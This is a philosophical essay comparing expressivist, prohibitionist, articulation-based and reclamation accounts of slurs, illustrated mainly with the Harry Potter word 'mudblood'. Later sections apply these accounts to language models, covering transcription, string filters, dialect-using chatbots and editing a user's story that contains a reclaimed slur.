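Jeshion rebuilds the objection as three claims about her own theory. A competent user of a slur may (I) feel no contempt at the time, (II) have no lasting feelings of contempt, or (III) lack contemptuous attitudes altogether. She accepts I and II and rejects III. Her case rests on seven points about contempt, which she draws from psychology and moral philosophy:

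1. Contempt is a complex but basic emotion, and typically a way of regarding someone.
2. It ranks people. To hold someone in contempt is to look down on them as lesser.
3. It differs from the behaviour that displays it, which can be anything from hatred or disgust to mocking laughter, pity or simple indifference.
4. A person can have it at a time when nothing in their behaviour shows it.
5. It has no distinctive feeling, unlike anger or fear.
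6. It is compatible with appreciating someone's good qualities.
7. People can have it without knowing.

A speaker can therefore properly use a word that expresses contempt without behaving contemptuously, without experiencing or communicating a "feeling of contempt", and while sincerely praising the target. Jeshion's example is someone who despises Donald Trump and says that "goddamn Trump" came into office in 2025 fantastically organised.

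Against III, Jeshion relies on her judgment from the last section that it sounds wrong to use a slur and then profess love for the group. She assumes that the speaker fully understands the slur and is using it as a weapon. She says we can make sense of such a speaker only by supposing that he is insincere or unaware of his own feelings.

A comparison with dogwhistles supports this. These are coded expressions with an innocent ordinary meaning, such as "inner city" in some American political speeches. A politician who uses the phrase to stir up racial fear can coherently add that he loves Black people, since nothing in its meaning conflicts with that, but a speaker who has just used a slur can't coherently profess love for its targets. Jeshion also rejects the contrast between "mudblood" and "goddamn muggle-born", because a declaration of love sounds equally wrong after either. She denies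 that the attitude has to explain slurs' force and attributes differences in force to other causes, discussed in the next section.

Her reply answers the examples of the habitual bigots and the school lunches. People can be habitually contemptuous of a group without feeling new contempt each time they use a slur, and they can enjoy the group's cooking while looking down on its members.

Jeshion's account makes contempt very hard to rule out. Contempt can look like pity or indifference, it needn't feel like anything, and the person who has it may not know. When a speaker denies having it, Jeshion can always answer that he is mistaken or insincere. Her one firm requirement is that the speaker regards the group as lesser, which keeps the theory from being empty. But she asks us to judge the test sentences on the assumption that the speaker is using the slur to derogate. Stojnić and Lepore could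 fairly complain that this assumption comes close to settling the question in advance.

A harder case is Crabbe, one of Draco's hangers-on. Suppose he calls Hermione a mudblood only to please Draco and has never formed a view of muggle-borns. He knows what the word is for, and he seems to have derogated her. Jeshion could insist that he looks down on muggle-borns without realising it, but that is just a guess. She could call his use insincere, but then she must explain how an insincere slur derogates.

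Expressivists can most naturally solve the Specificity Problem by comparing slurs with apologies. A person who apologises without regret has still apologised. In *Slurs and speech acts*, Frigerio and Tenchini treat slurs as tools for performing an expressive speech act, a category that philosophers usually take to include apologising and thanking. On that approach, Crabbe can perform the act without having the attitude that normally goes with it. But expressivists who accept this solution must give up Jeshion's requirement that competent speakers actually have contempt.

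### Could a language model express contempt?

A language model is a more extreme case than Crabbe, because it may have no attitudes towards anyone and can still produce the slur. Producing a word that convention ties to contempt doesn't require having contempt. The accounts differ over how much beyond the word itself is needed to express contempt.

Potts's theory comes close to requiring only a sign of emotion. Croom quotes him as saying that people use "damn" when they are in a heightened emotional state "or wish to create that impression". A model that adds "damn" to a user's complaint about a dog can create that impression without being in that state. The numerical version of his theory fits models less well, because it records how one individual feels about another, and there would be nothing to record if the model had no feelings.

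Part of Camp's account also applies to text written by AI systems. If understanding "mudblood" brings a perspective to mind, it does so whether a person or an AI system wrote the word. But the word can accurately signal allegiance only if somebody has that allegiance. Nunberg's account requires an audience that recognises which group the word belongs to, and a speaker who adopts that group's way of talking. Language models are good at imitating how groups talk, but that doesn't make them members of those groups.

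On Bolinger's account, a speaker can signal contempt without any hostile intention, provided they know both the slur and its neutral alternative and choose freely between them. A model that can explain why "mudblood" is offensive and offer "muggle-born" instead arguably has that knowledge. In case A, where a user asks for a taunt, the model also has a free choice, because it could decline. But the signal depends on a link between using the slur and feeling contempt, and that link is much weaker for a system that writes slurs because users request them. A classmate who receives the taunt and assumes a person wrote it could reasonably infer contempt. She would probably be right about the user who sent it, whether or not the model feels any.

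Jeshion's account requires the most of a speaker, because on her view a slur derogates only when someone who has contempt uses it sincerely. But she also says that contempt has no distinctive feeling and that people can be unaware of their own. A model's lack of feelings therefore wouldn't by itself settle whether it can derogate. It would matter whether the model regards some people as lesser. A model that consistently marked down muggle-born job applicants might come closer to that than one that wrote "mudblood" once on request. Richard's account also seems to require a speaker who can think, since he derives the truth of a classification from the thought the speaker expresses in making it.

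The distinction affects who is to blame. *No Harm, Still Foul* argues that the basic wrong of slurring is the expressive act itself, whatever its effects. If a model can't perform that act, it doesn't commit that wrong, but the user who sends the taunt does. In case D, the novelist's dialogue, readers attribute the contempt to the character, much as they attribute the annoyance in a directly quoted "damn" to the person quoted.

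A model that called Hermione a mudblood in its own voice might add that, as an AI, it has no feelings about muggle-borns. If that were true, then on Jeshion's theory the model wouldn't have derogated her. But Hermione would still have read a word whose established use is to show contempt for people like her.

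## Do slurs offend because the words are forbidden?

A slur can hurt Hermione even when nobody meant anything by it, so perhaps the offence comes from the word itself rather than from its meaning or the speaker's contempt. The philosopher Ernie Lepore has helped develop three versions of this idea. He and Luvell Anderson argued in 2013 that slurs offend because they are forbidden. Later, he and Matthew Stone attributed the offence to associations the words evoke. He now argues, with Una Stojnić, that those associations are tied to a slur's sound and spelling.

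### A ban on the word

The argument of *Slurring Words* is short:

1. When a community bans a word, anyone who says it risks offending the people who respect the ban.
2. The ban covers every occurrence of the word, including those in questions, denials and quotations.
3. Slurs are words under such a ban.
4. So saying a slur risks offence wherever it occurs and whatever the speaker means.

The ban comes from what Anderson and Lepore call the "relevant individuals". These are usually members of the target group, but not always, since somebody else would have to object to a slur for infants. A ban works only if other people go along with it. Jesse Jackson told the 1988 Democratic National Convention that people should stop saying "black", but people kept using the word. Many African Americans had good associations with it, from "Black Power" among other things.

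Anderson and Lepore think breaking the ban offends people partly because it denies a group self-determination. African Americans once called themselves "colored", and the word became unacceptable partly because of its history and partly because they wanted to choose their own name. Someone who keeps using the old name overrides that choice. Anderson and Lepore also think everyone shares some responsibility for enforcing the ban, which is why bystanders who keep quiet can feel tainted. Some slurs offend more than others because people with painful memories of a word care more about getting rid of it.

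Quoting a slur still breaks the ban, because the quotation contains the word. Newsreaders say "the n-word" even when no viewer could mistake the report for an insult. Reports without quotation marks are worse. If Ron says that Draco called Hermione a mudblood, Ron has broken the ban himself without establishing that Draco did, since Draco might have said something equally nasty in other words. Anderson and Lepore therefore recommend "silentism", a general policy of neither using nor mentioning slurs.

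Like most bans, this one has exceptions. Trade sanctions usually exempt medical supplies, and a ban on a slur may similarly exempt in-group speakers in some circumstances. Anderson and Lepore also accept that some uses in teaching don't slur anyone. They must be relying on something like that exception, because their paper prints many slurs in full. Comedy is a less reliable excuse. When the comedian Andy Dick said the n-word on stage to comment on another comedian's racist outburst, nobody laughed. Anderson and Lepore leave open how such exceptions arise and what keeps them in place.

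### What a ban leaves unexplained

People presumably had some reason for banning "mudblood". Lepore, who has since abandoned prohibitionism, now thinks that slurs are taboo because they are offensive, not the reverse. In 2013 he and Anderson answered this objection by arguing that a ban can start with an edict, an ugly history or an abusive original meaning, but that once it is in force, the ban itself causes the offence.

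That answer is coherent, since rules do outlast their reasons, but it fits less well with how such bans spread. *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs* (Antony, 2025) repeats a history of the word "Negro" from the magazine *Slate*. Stokely Carmichael, the activist who coined "black power" in 1966, went on to argue that "Negro" implied inferiority. More than two-thirds of Black Americans still preferred "Negro" in 1968, but by 1974 a majority preferred "black". Carmichael had to persuade people that something was wrong with the word before they would give it up.

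Breaking a taboo also often causes nothing like the offence of a slur. Lepore's examples include the devil's name, which people avoided for fear of summoning him, and the Russian Empire's nineteenth-century bans on Ukrainian, Polish and other languages. Speaking Ukrainian broke the ban without slurring anybody. A prohibitionist could reply that it matters whose ban it is. Speaking Ukrainian defied the tsar, while saying "mudblood" defies the muggle-borns who asked not to be called that. This seems right, but then the offence depends on who objects and why, not just on the existence of a ban.

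The prohibition theory also has trouble with new slurs. Suppose Draco invents a word for muggle-borns and shouts it at Hermione. She has every reason to feel insulted, though nobody has had time to ban the word. *Slurring Words* leaves room for this, since it denies only that slurs need offensive content and allows that someone could coin a word that offends through its meaning. "Mudblood" may have started that way, since both halves of the word are insulting. But then the word insulted people before it was banned, and it is hard to see why its meaning would stop insulting them after the ban.

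A ban also doesn't explain derogation. In Jeshion's example of the two homophobic friends, breaking the ban offends nobody present, yet the speaker still derogates the man. Jeshion accepts that breaking a taboo offends people who care about it, but denies that this is how slurs derogate. Anderson and Lepore set out to explain offence, so they could agree with her, but they would then need another account of how Draco derogates muggle-borns when he is alone with his friends.

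### The sting inside quotation marks

Lepore's main reason for looking beyond meaning is that the sting of a slur survives almost anything a speaker does to the sentence around it. He and Stojnić call this hyperprojectivity. Negation and reports came up earlier, but quotation is the more striking case. Compare:

- "Italian" has 7 letters.
- "Mudblood" has 8 letters.

The sentence about "Italian" isn't about Italians, and would be just as true if the word meant "teapot". By the same reasoning, the sentence about "mudblood" isn't about muggle-borns, but a muggle-born who heard it might still wince. Stojnić and Lepore argue that a quoted slur still offends even though quotation suspends its meaning, so its offensiveness cannot be part of its meaning.

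They support the claim about quotation with several kinds of words. Someone who says that "ouch" means ouch isn't expressing pain, and someone who says that "vous" means vous isn't being polite. Expressivists therefore face the problem too, because quoting a word stops it from expressing feelings as well as from describing things.

These examples also have an unquoted word on the right-hand side, and Lepore argues that the speaker isn't merely mentioning it, because a synonym can replace it, as in "'bachelor' means unmarried man". Synonyms can't be swapped this way inside quotation marks, since "bachelor" has eight letters and "unmarried man" doesn't. So a slur's meaning should have no effect even in this unquoted position, yet "'mudblood' means mudblood" sounds offensive.

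Lepore cites a *New York Times* disclaimer as evidence that slurs can still offend when they are only being discussed. The newspaper put it above an essay that discussed the n-word and spelled it out. Stojnić and Lepore also cite experiments on quoted slurs, which a later section describes.

The argument establishes less than its proponents want. Some people wince at "'Burst eyeball' has 12 letters" because of what the phrase means. It makes them think of a burst eyeball, even though the speaker hasn't said that anyone's eyeball burst. A quoted slur could likewise remind people of the contempt it normally expresses, without committing the speaker to that contempt. Jeshion mentions a proposal of this kind by Rinner and Hieke. If this proposal is correct, hyperprojectivity is evidence against the view that a quoted slur always conveys its usual content, but not against the view that slurs offend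 because of that content.

Antony suspects that some of the evidence reflects the difficulty of marking quotations in speech. Listeners may not know whether "Draco said that Hermione is a mudblood" is a paraphrase or a quotation. She imagines a prosecutor who apologises in advance, explains that the jury needs the exact words, and then quotes the slur. Muggle-borns in the courtroom might still find it painful to hear, but she thinks their feelings would differ in kind from those a hateful use provokes.

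### From the word to its sound

The philosopher Gottlob Frege noticed that "dog" and "cur" apply to the same animals, though only "cur" is insulting. He called this kind of difference tone. *Slurring Words* rejected tone as an explanation of slurs because Frege had defined it as subjective. If "mudblood" were offensive because of each hearer's private associations, it would be odd that nearly everyone agrees it is offensive. Anderson and Lepore also argued that associations everyone shares are on the way to becoming part of a word's meaning.

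*Slurs and tone* (LePore and Stone, 2018) nevertheless returns to Frege's idea and proposes that a slur sets off a kind of imaginative engagement that rouses objectionable states of mind. *Articulations and associations* (Stone, 2025) explains that these associations come from a word's history and the open-ended ways audiences interpret it, and that no convention fixes them. This partly answers the earlier objection, because two muggle-borns can know the same history and still think of different things when they hear "mudblood", one of a school bully and the other of a relative's trial. The account also gives people a reason to ban the word, which prohibitionism lacked.

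On this view, the associations still belong to the word. *Inflammatory Language* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025) argues that they belong to its articulations, which are ways of presenting the word in a medium such as speech, print, sign language or Braille. "Color" and "colour", for example, are two articulations of one word. On the articulation account, certain articulations of a slur set off bad associations, which vary between hearers and change over time. A speaker who mangles "mudblood" beyond recognition has still said the slur, but it doesn't offend.

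Their main evidence is what they call inheritance, in which an innocent expression picks up a slur's sting by resembling it:

- In 1999 David Howard, an aide to the mayor of Washington, D.C., described a budget with an old-fashioned word for "stingy". It sounds like the n-word but is unrelated in origin and meaning. A Black colleague complained, and Howard resigned.
- In the 2020 lecture behind case F, the Mandarin filler word upset some of the students.
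- Krispy Kreme ran an Australian advertisement in which doughnuts replaced the letter "o" in "congratulations". Part of the word then happened to match a racial slur. The company withdrew the advertisement and apologised.

Nobody used or mentioned a slur in any of these cases, so Stojnić and Lepore conclude that neither the meaning of a slur nor a ban on the word could have caused the reaction.

They add an example in which the word stays the same and only its written form changes. Chinese has had two characters for Yao, the name of an ethnic group. They sound identical, but one contains a component meaning "person" and the other a component meaning "beast", and only the "beast" character is offensive. This shows that a written form can be offensive when the spoken word isn't. But the character is presumably offensive because the component means "beast", so the example gives little support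 to the claim that slurs offend for reasons unrelated to meaning.

Prohibitionists also have a possible reply. *Slurring Words* suggested, in discussing the Washington remark, that some bans are so severe that speakers should avoid similar words too. Such bans have precedents. Stone describes mourning taboos among Indigenous Australians that forbid speaking a dead person's name, and in some communities people also avoid words that sound like it.

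Philosophers disagree about how common inheritance is. Stojnić and Lepore call it quite common, whereas Jeshion says that outrage over words that merely sound like slurs is exceptionally rare unless the slur is the n-word. Hom points out that "chin" and "sink" resemble a slur for Chinese people but bother nobody, and that racists have used "Monday" in place of the n-word, though the two sound nothing alike. The articulation account needs to explain why some words that resemble slurs inherit their offensiveness when most do not.

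Suspicion about the speaker's motives may partly explain the offense. Howard chose a rare word when "stingy" was available, and some commentators thought he should have known better. Suspicion is a much less plausible explanation for the anger at a doughnut company, which had nothing to gain from printing half a slur, or at a lecturer who explained his example beforehand. These two accidents therefore support Stojnić and Lepore's view better than the Washington case does, although some of the anger may have been about carelessness.

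### Does one mechanism have to explain everything?

Jeshion thinks the argument from inheritance is missing a premise. It concludes that content theories are defective because a slur's content can't explain why a similar-sounding word upsets people. That follows only if a theory must explain every reaction with a single mechanism. Jeshion sees no reason to accept that requirement, and several theorists already combine mechanisms. Rappaport, for example, explains the effect of mentioned slurs by how the brain processes their sounds, and gives a separate account of what speakers communicate when they use slurs.

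In Jeshion's own theory, slurs express contempt, and other mechanisms explain why some have more force than others. A slur can bring stereotypes to mind. It can compound the effects of a group's past and present oppression, so a slur for a long-persecuted group does more damage than one for a powerful group. It may also break a strong taboo or a weak one. Two slurs for muggle-borns could therefore express the same contempt, yet one could hurt much more than the other. As for words that merely sound like slurs, Jeshion finds it unsurprising that people sometimes react to something that resembles an offensive act as if it were offensive.

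Stojnić and Lepore can reply that one explanation is better than four. Jeshion agrees that theorists shouldn't add a mechanism whenever they meet an awkward example, but she doesn't fully specify when they may add one. A sensible minimum would be to require separate evidence for each mechanism. Taboos and stereotypes easily meet that standard, since both affect people in situations that don't involve slurs.

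Jeshion argues that the single explanation fails for derogation. The man in her example has no associations with the f-word, and the two friends are comfortable with theirs. If the slur's power came wholly from the bad associations its sound triggers, it's unclear how the speaker could have derogated the man.

Antony defends a simpler, lexical account, on which the word itself is offensive because of its history. Typically, outsiders gave the group this name while oppressing or dominating it, and people who approve of that treatment or want to restore it still use the name. She took this account from Anderson and Lepore but dropped their appeal to a ban on the word. In her view, the sound matters because people recognise the word by it. She doesn't see why the sound of "mudblood" would trigger anything bad if it weren't the sound of an offensive word.

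Antony illustrates this with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A New York policeman tried to stop him lighting his pipe on the way out of a subway station, and said that if he let one person get away with it he would have to let everyone. "Who do you think you are, Kant?" Morgenbesser asked. The officer apparently heard the c-word and took him to the police station. Antony thinks the officer might have laughed if he had realised that the word was "Kant". If Morgenbesser had meant the c-word and mispronounced it, the officer would probably have taken offence on finding out. The sound is the same in both cases, and the officer's reaction depends on which word he thinks he heard.

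Stojnić and Lepore answer that the students in 2020 knew which word they were hearing. Antony responds that people recognise words so quickly that they may not notice doing it, and introspection can't show whether recognition came first. Stone adds a reason to distrust what people say about sounds. Many people who hate the word "moist" blame its sound, but Thibodeau found that its association with disgusting bodily functions better explains their dislike.

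Antony also describes a case in which Hermione doesn't hear the slur but is told, "Draco called you a you-know-what." Antony expects her to react much as she would to the slur itself, which is a believable guess about an imaginary case. Together with the Mandarin lecture, this suggests that people can react to a slur's sound even when they know the word isn't the slur, and can react to learning that a slur was used without hearing it. A theory with several mechanisms can allow for both reactions.

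### The Mandarin filler in a transcript

In case F, an AI system has no reason to treat 那个 as a slur. The word doesn't describe Black people, the speaker isn't expressing contempt, and Mandarin speakers don't prohibit the word, which is one of the most common in their language. The articulation account predicts that some English speakers will still react to the sound. It also suggests that written transcripts can avoid this reaction by using the Chinese characters.

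Romanised spelling needs a little more care because, although the standard forms, *nàge* and *nèige*, look nothing like the n-word, a transcriber who respells the sound for English readers could produce something that does. The worst mistake would be to transcribe the Mandarin as English and print the n-word, because the transcript would falsely attribute a slur to the speaker. The system therefore has to identify the language before it transcribes anything.

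If the system reads the transcript aloud, listeners will again hear the Mandarin filler that sounds like an English slur. For an English-speaking audience, the system could translate the filler as "um". Removing it from a Mandarin recording would disrupt ordinary speech to prevent a reaction that, as Hom observes, Mandarin speakers mostly don't have. A system that screens the transcript for slurs should find none. A listener's complaint would be evidence that someone took offence, but it wouldn't show that the speaker derogated anyone.

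### Masked spellings and string filters

Lepore contrasts two ways to soften a report of a slur. "'You mudbl\*\*d,' Draco yelled" is an ordinary sentence, but "'You the M-word,' Draco yelled" is not. He infers that "mudbl\*\*d" is an unusual spelling of the slur, while "the M-word" only describes it. On the articulation account, the asterisks should make the slur much less offensive, because the associations belong to the standard spelling. Some offense may remain, since a reader who silently pronounces the whole word supplies the missing sound. The associations also change with use, so a masked spelling that bigots adopt to evade moderators could become offensive too.

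"Mudbl\*\*ds don't belong at this school" derogates muggle-borns as much as the same sentence spelled normally, and an AI judge should treat the two alike. An AI system has more reason to use asterisks when it relays somebody else's words. In case C, it could spare the person reading the complaint the sight of the slur and still make clear which word the abuser chose. But if Antony is right about "you-know-what", masking the slur does little for the user the message was meant to hurt, because she already knows what it called her.

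A filter that matches strings of letters works much like a ban on a word. It blocks "mudblood" whether it appears in a threat, a dictionary entry or a victim's complaint. But the bans that Anderson and Lepore describe depend on people, who can make exceptions for particular speakers, extend the ban to new words and let it lapse. "Tory" and "Whig," for example, began as slurs and are now ordinary political names. A filter with such words on its list would keep blocking them until someone edited the list.

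Some bans on words depend on what the word refers to, rather than on the string itself, so enforcing them requires knowing what a sentence is about. Stone's example is Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, where the authorities punished people for calling the invasion a "war" but went on commemorating the "Great Patriotic War".

String matching is also a poor imitation of the articulation account, because it compares letters, not the associations people have with them. A filter checking the text of the Krispy Kreme advertisement would find only "congratulations", because the slur is visible only in the picture. It would also miss "mudbl\*\*d" unless someone had listed that spelling, though most readers would recognise it immediately.

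Software that learns from the contexts of words can do better. Stone discusses word2vec, a 2013 model that represents each word based on the words that appear near it in a huge body of text. The model picked up stereotypes, such as a link between sewing and women. A system trained this way could in principle detect that "Monday" is appearing where slurs usually do.

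## How does a group reclaim a slur, and could an AI use the reclaimed word?

Muggle-borns who are sick of hearing "mudblood" could campaign to ban the word, or they could start using it themselves. Suppose they use it, and a generation later two muggle-born friends greet each other with "All right, mudblood?" Philosophers mostly argue about the outcome of reclamation, meaning what the word does when the friends say it, rather than the process that led there. The hardest fact to explain is that Draco would usually still insult people with the same greeting, even if he had long since given up his family's views.

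### How a slur becomes a badge or a greeting

Jeshion describes the process in four stages, which Jusińska (2021), in *Slur Reclamation*, compares with the histories of "queer" and the n-word:

1. People use the word under its old conventions, as an insult.
2. Some members of the group use it in a new way, often to defy those conventions.
3. Others imitate them, with or without a political aim.
4. New conventions take hold, and either replace the old ones or exist alongside them.

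In the 1980s "queer" was the most common and harmful slur for gay and trans people. Members of the activist group Queer Nation helped write a leaflet, "Queers Read This", for New York's 1990 Gay Pride Parade. They wanted a more defiant word than "gay", and told readers that straight people were their enemy. According to the linguist Brontsema, the wider public missed the difference and treated "queer" as a synonym for "gay" and "lesbian". The activists started the change in the word's meaning but had little control over it, and today "queer" is mostly an umbrella term.

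The n-word has no such founding moment. Rahman, another linguist, traces Black speakers' own use of it to communities of enslaved people. One speaker can rarely reclaim a word alone. In *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs*, Ritchie (2017) considers whether Barack Obama reclaimed "Obamacare" alone by tweeting it approvingly in 2012, but notes that the White House also used emails, a website and a hashtag.

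Jeshion distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of the group use the word with open pride and present it to everyone as a fitting name for themselves. Her examples are "queer" and "Black." In insular reclamation, as with the n-word and the b-word, members use the word among themselves to show camaraderie in the face of oppression, and do not offer it to outsiders. Pride reclamation is sincere from the start, whereas insular reclamation begins with irony, like the mock insults friends trade.

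Members of a group also use slurs for themselves without reclaiming them. Zeman, in *Three Rich-Lexicon Theories of Slurs*, cites a 2009 Romanian government report in which 66 per cent of Roma respondents said they usually referred to themselves and their community by a word he classes as an ethnic slur. Asked how offensive they found it, 38.3 per cent chose "not offensive at all" and 26 per cent "very offensive". Zeman thinks such speakers are simply saying which ethnic group they belong to.

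Writers disagree about whether reclamation helps a group. Ritchie cites a 2013 study by Galinsky and colleagues, who found that people felt more powerful when they labelled themselves with a slur, and that the slur then seemed less negative. Jabari Asim argues that Black people who embrace the n-word chain themselves to white delusions.

### A second meaning

Many theorists say that a reclaimed slur has two meanings, as "bank" does. An expressivist can say simply that the word's contempt has turned into approval.

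Anderson and Lepore object to the view that a reclaimed slur is ambiguous, because ambiguity doesn't normally restrict who can use a word in which sense. Anyone can use "bank" to mean the side of a river, so if "mudblood" had a friendly sense, Draco ought to be able to use it too. Ritchie calls this the Appropriation Worry. Saying that the reclaimed word expresses approval instead of contempt doesn't answer it, since outsiders can approve of a group too.

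Jeshion has a better answer for insular words. If "mudblood" now signals camaraderie among people who face the same prejudice, Draco has no such camaraderie to signal. Pavone, who rejects the ambiguity theory, replies that the speaker's status shouldn't matter once a new meaning is established, but that doesn't seem to follow. Ritchie describes a study of children in a Japanese middle school. Japanese has several words for "I", and popular boys called themselves *ore* while unpopular boys used *boku*. Unpopular boys who tried *ore* were often bullied or beaten up by other children, though presumably everyone understood what they meant. So a convention can govern who may use a word as well as what it means. But an ambiguity theorist has to add that convention to the theory, because a word can have a second meaning without any limit on who may use it.

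Ritchie puts the restriction inside the second meaning. Take "I'm going out with my mudbloods tonight". On either meaning, the speaker says that she is going out with some muggle-borns. The difference lies in what the word adds:

- Old meaning: they are contemptible for being muggle-born.
- Reclaimed meaning: we muggle-borns are admirable for being muggle-born.

"We" has to include the speaker. A woman can say "We are less likely to contract the disease than men are" and mean women in general, but a man can't. Draco can't say "we muggle-borns" because he isn't one, so hearers give the slur its old meaning when he uses it. Ritchie prefers "we" to "I" because a muggle-born with a low opinion of herself can still use the reclaimed slur to praise her group.

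This account predicts that Draco will fail, but partly because Ritchie designed the new meaning to exclude him. Independent evidence that the word contains a hidden "we" would make the account more convincing. The account also doesn't fit "queer", which Ritchie sets aside because straight people can now use it in its positive sense.

### Echoing the bigot

On Bianchi's account, a slur can be reclaimed without changing its meaning. In her example, a gay man tells a gay friend that he's sure a new colleague is an f-word. He is saying that the colleague is gay while echoing the homophobe's contempt to mock it. Similarly, someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour echoes an optimistic forecast to mock it.

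Irony works only if hearers can tell that the speaker rejects what he is echoing. When a gay man uses the f-slur, his being gay is strong evidence that he rejects the contempt the slur expresses. A straight man may reject it just as firmly, but hearers could easily take him for a homophobe.

Bianchi therefore needs no special rule about membership, which is an advantage. Her account also allows exceptions when everyone present knows the outsider's views. Its weakness is pride reclamation, since people who chant "We're here! We're queer! Get used to it!" aren't being ironic. Bianchi accepts that "queer" has by now changed its meaning, and Jusińska combines Bianchi's account with Jeshion's. On the combined view, mechanisms like irony explain how the new uses begin, and the word acquires a second meaning as those uses spread.

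### Exemptions and forms of address

Anderson and Lepore hold that the friends can say "mudblood" because the ban on the word exempts them. It is natural for people who impose a ban to exempt themselves, but the exemption only restates the rule about who may say the word. It also explains why the greeting is harmless but not why it is warm.

Anderson's later work on forms of address helps explain the warmth. Zeman reports Anderson's observation that Black speakers often use the n-word, pronounced without its final "r", to mean something like "friend" or "man". Such uses can be positive, neutral or negative. What people may call each other generally depends on their relationship. For example, a defendant who calls the judge "mate" knows what the word means but doesn't have the relationship with the judge that would make it appropriate.

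### Slurs as warnings

Pavone thinks slurs are warnings that include an order to despise a group. "Hermione is a mudblood" means roughly "Hermione is muggle-born. Despise muggle-borns for it!" On this theory, the word keeps that meaning even after reclamation. Friends who use it among themselves issue the order ironically and so convey the opposite. Someone who uses the word with pride issues the order the way a boxer invites an opponent to hit him, to show that he can take it.

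The theory explains why Draco couldn't begin a pride reclamation, since he can't show resilience to contempt that nobody has directed at him. But pride words are the ones that outsiders eventually get to use, which Pavone says they do by echoing the group in solidarity. Insular words are restricted much more strictly, but Pavone relies on irony for those, and Draco can be ironic too. The theory seems to need Bianchi's point about people who overhear to explain why he still can't use them. Also, the name "Queer Studies department" doesn't seem to contain an order to despise anyone.

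Two other approaches start from the speaker's social position. In *A metapragmatic stereotype-based account of reclamation*, Lo Guercio and Carranza (2025) appeal to stereotypes about how people use words. That could explain Draco's difficulty, since a wizard from his family who says "mudblood" fits the stereotype of a bigot. *Reclamation and the Epistemic Objectionability of Slurs* connects reclamation with a group defining itself, which Draco can't do for muggle-borns.

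### Friends of the group

Ron isn't muggle-born, but he is one of Hermione's closest friends. Could he greet her as "mudblood"? Cepollaro and Dan López de Sa argue that a speaker needs an appropriate relationship with the group but needn't belong to it. The legal scholar Randall Kennedy similarly thinks that a white person can have a relationship with a Black person in which he may properly feel authorised to use the n-word, at least within that relationship.

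Ritchie offers two ways to explain how an ally like Ron can use a reclaimed slur. He might count as muggle-born for the purposes of the conversation, or he might literally slur muggle-borns while everyone present understands that he means to show solidarity. Ritchie suggests that the first may be preferable because it treats members and allies alike. The second is easier to believe, though, because nobody present thinks Ron is muggle-born.

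Membership isn't always clear either. Fans of the Brazilian football club Flamengo reclaimed a slur for people who live in slums after rival fans used it against them. Presumably some Flamengo fans had never lived in a slum. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of community attitudes to reclaimed language, notes that a slur may even describe a mix of members and outsiders.

### Do users want a chatbot to talk like them?

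A language model belongs to no targeted group, but a developer can give it a persona that claims to. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, describe Liv, a Meta profile on Instagram and Facebook that presented itself as a "proud Black queer momma of two". Critics called Liv a caricature, and Meta shut down Liv and similar profiles after they went viral in 2025. On Ritchie's account, a persona wouldn't let the model use the reclaimed word, because "we" picks out groups the speaker actually belongs to. Wang and colleagues also interviewed 12 users of AI companions about chatbots with an assigned race. Some disliked overt racial signalling but still expected culturally distinctive answers.

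Recent experiments offer some evidence of how people react when a chatbot uses their dialect or slang. They weren't designed to test reclaimed slurs, so they are only indirect evidence about case E. The largest, *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang. Each participant watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. The chatbot suggested answers in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own dialect or slang for the other. Participants could accept a suggestion or work the answer out themselves.

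The table shows which version did better among the roughly 400 people in each group who recognised the dialect or slang. The numbers are differences measured in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggestions | Standard, 0.12 | No significant difference |
| Trust | Standard, 0.19 | No significant difference |
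| Satisfaction | Standard, 0.20 | No significant difference |
| Less frustration | Standard, 0.21 | Standard, 0.25 |
| Sense of a social presence | No significant difference | Slang, 0.23 |
| Overall preference | Standard, 0.44 | No significant difference |

The comments were more divided than these averages show. One participant enjoyed being called "diva", while another thought the chatbot was mocking LGBT people. A Black participant objected to a chatbot talking this way, particularly if its programmer wasn't Black. Better imitation wouldn't remove that objection. But slang is out of place in a quiz about videos, and people might be more receptive to it in a friendly chat.

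Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, had three language models rewrite chatbot dialogues in light, medium and heavy African American English, and 12 students who speak the dialect rated the results. They rated the standard English version highest on every characteristic and heavy dialect generally lowest. For speech, however, eight raters preferred an African American voice to a standard one, provided that the wording stayed standard or nearly so. These are small groups from one university, but the results suggest that people can welcome a familiar voice and still dislike an exaggerated imitation in text.

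In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, 2025), Black American participants wanted to decide for themselves when a model should use African American English. They tended to prefer mainstream English in formal settings and were more interested in the dialect in informal ones. When a model was given suitable prompts and examples, they judged its dialect about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech.

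Models already use little African American English unless users ask for it. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, found that one open model produced features of African American English at 0.9 per cent of their rate in authentic text by default, and at 56.7 per cent on request. They also found that preference training, which teaches a model to prefer some replies to others, favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten model families they studied. They say that the speakers of a variety should decide whether models reply in it. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether developers should build models that use African American English at all, given the concern that models exploit Black artists' work without credit or payment.

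### Editing a story that contains a reclaimed word

In case E, a gay user's fond story calls his friends the f-word. The accounts suggest different answers depending on whether the AI edits his text, uses the word in a reply to him, or adds it where he hadn't used it.

| Account | Edits his text | Uses the word in its reply | Introduces the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second meaning (Jeshion) | Yes, the word keeps his meaning. | No, the AI shares no oppression with him. | Only in his voice, if he uses the word that way. |
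| Hidden "we" (Ritchie) | Yes, "we" means him and other gay men. | No, the AI has no "we" to speak for. | Only in his voice. |
| Ironic echo (Bianchi) | Yes, if the mockery of bigots stays clear. | Risky, since others may misread it. | Riskier, with less context to go on. |
| Exemption (Anderson and Lepore) | Unclear whether his exemption covers a helper. | No. | No. |
| Warning (Pavone) | Yes, the irony is his. | Perhaps as irony. | Perhaps as irony. |

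When an AI edits a user's draft, the user is still the one speaking. A man who writes speeches for a female senator can write "we women" without claiming to be a woman, because she will deliver the line. By the same reasoning, if a user calls his friends the f-slur in his draft, the AI can use the word in a new sentence about them, as long as he sees the change and can reject it.

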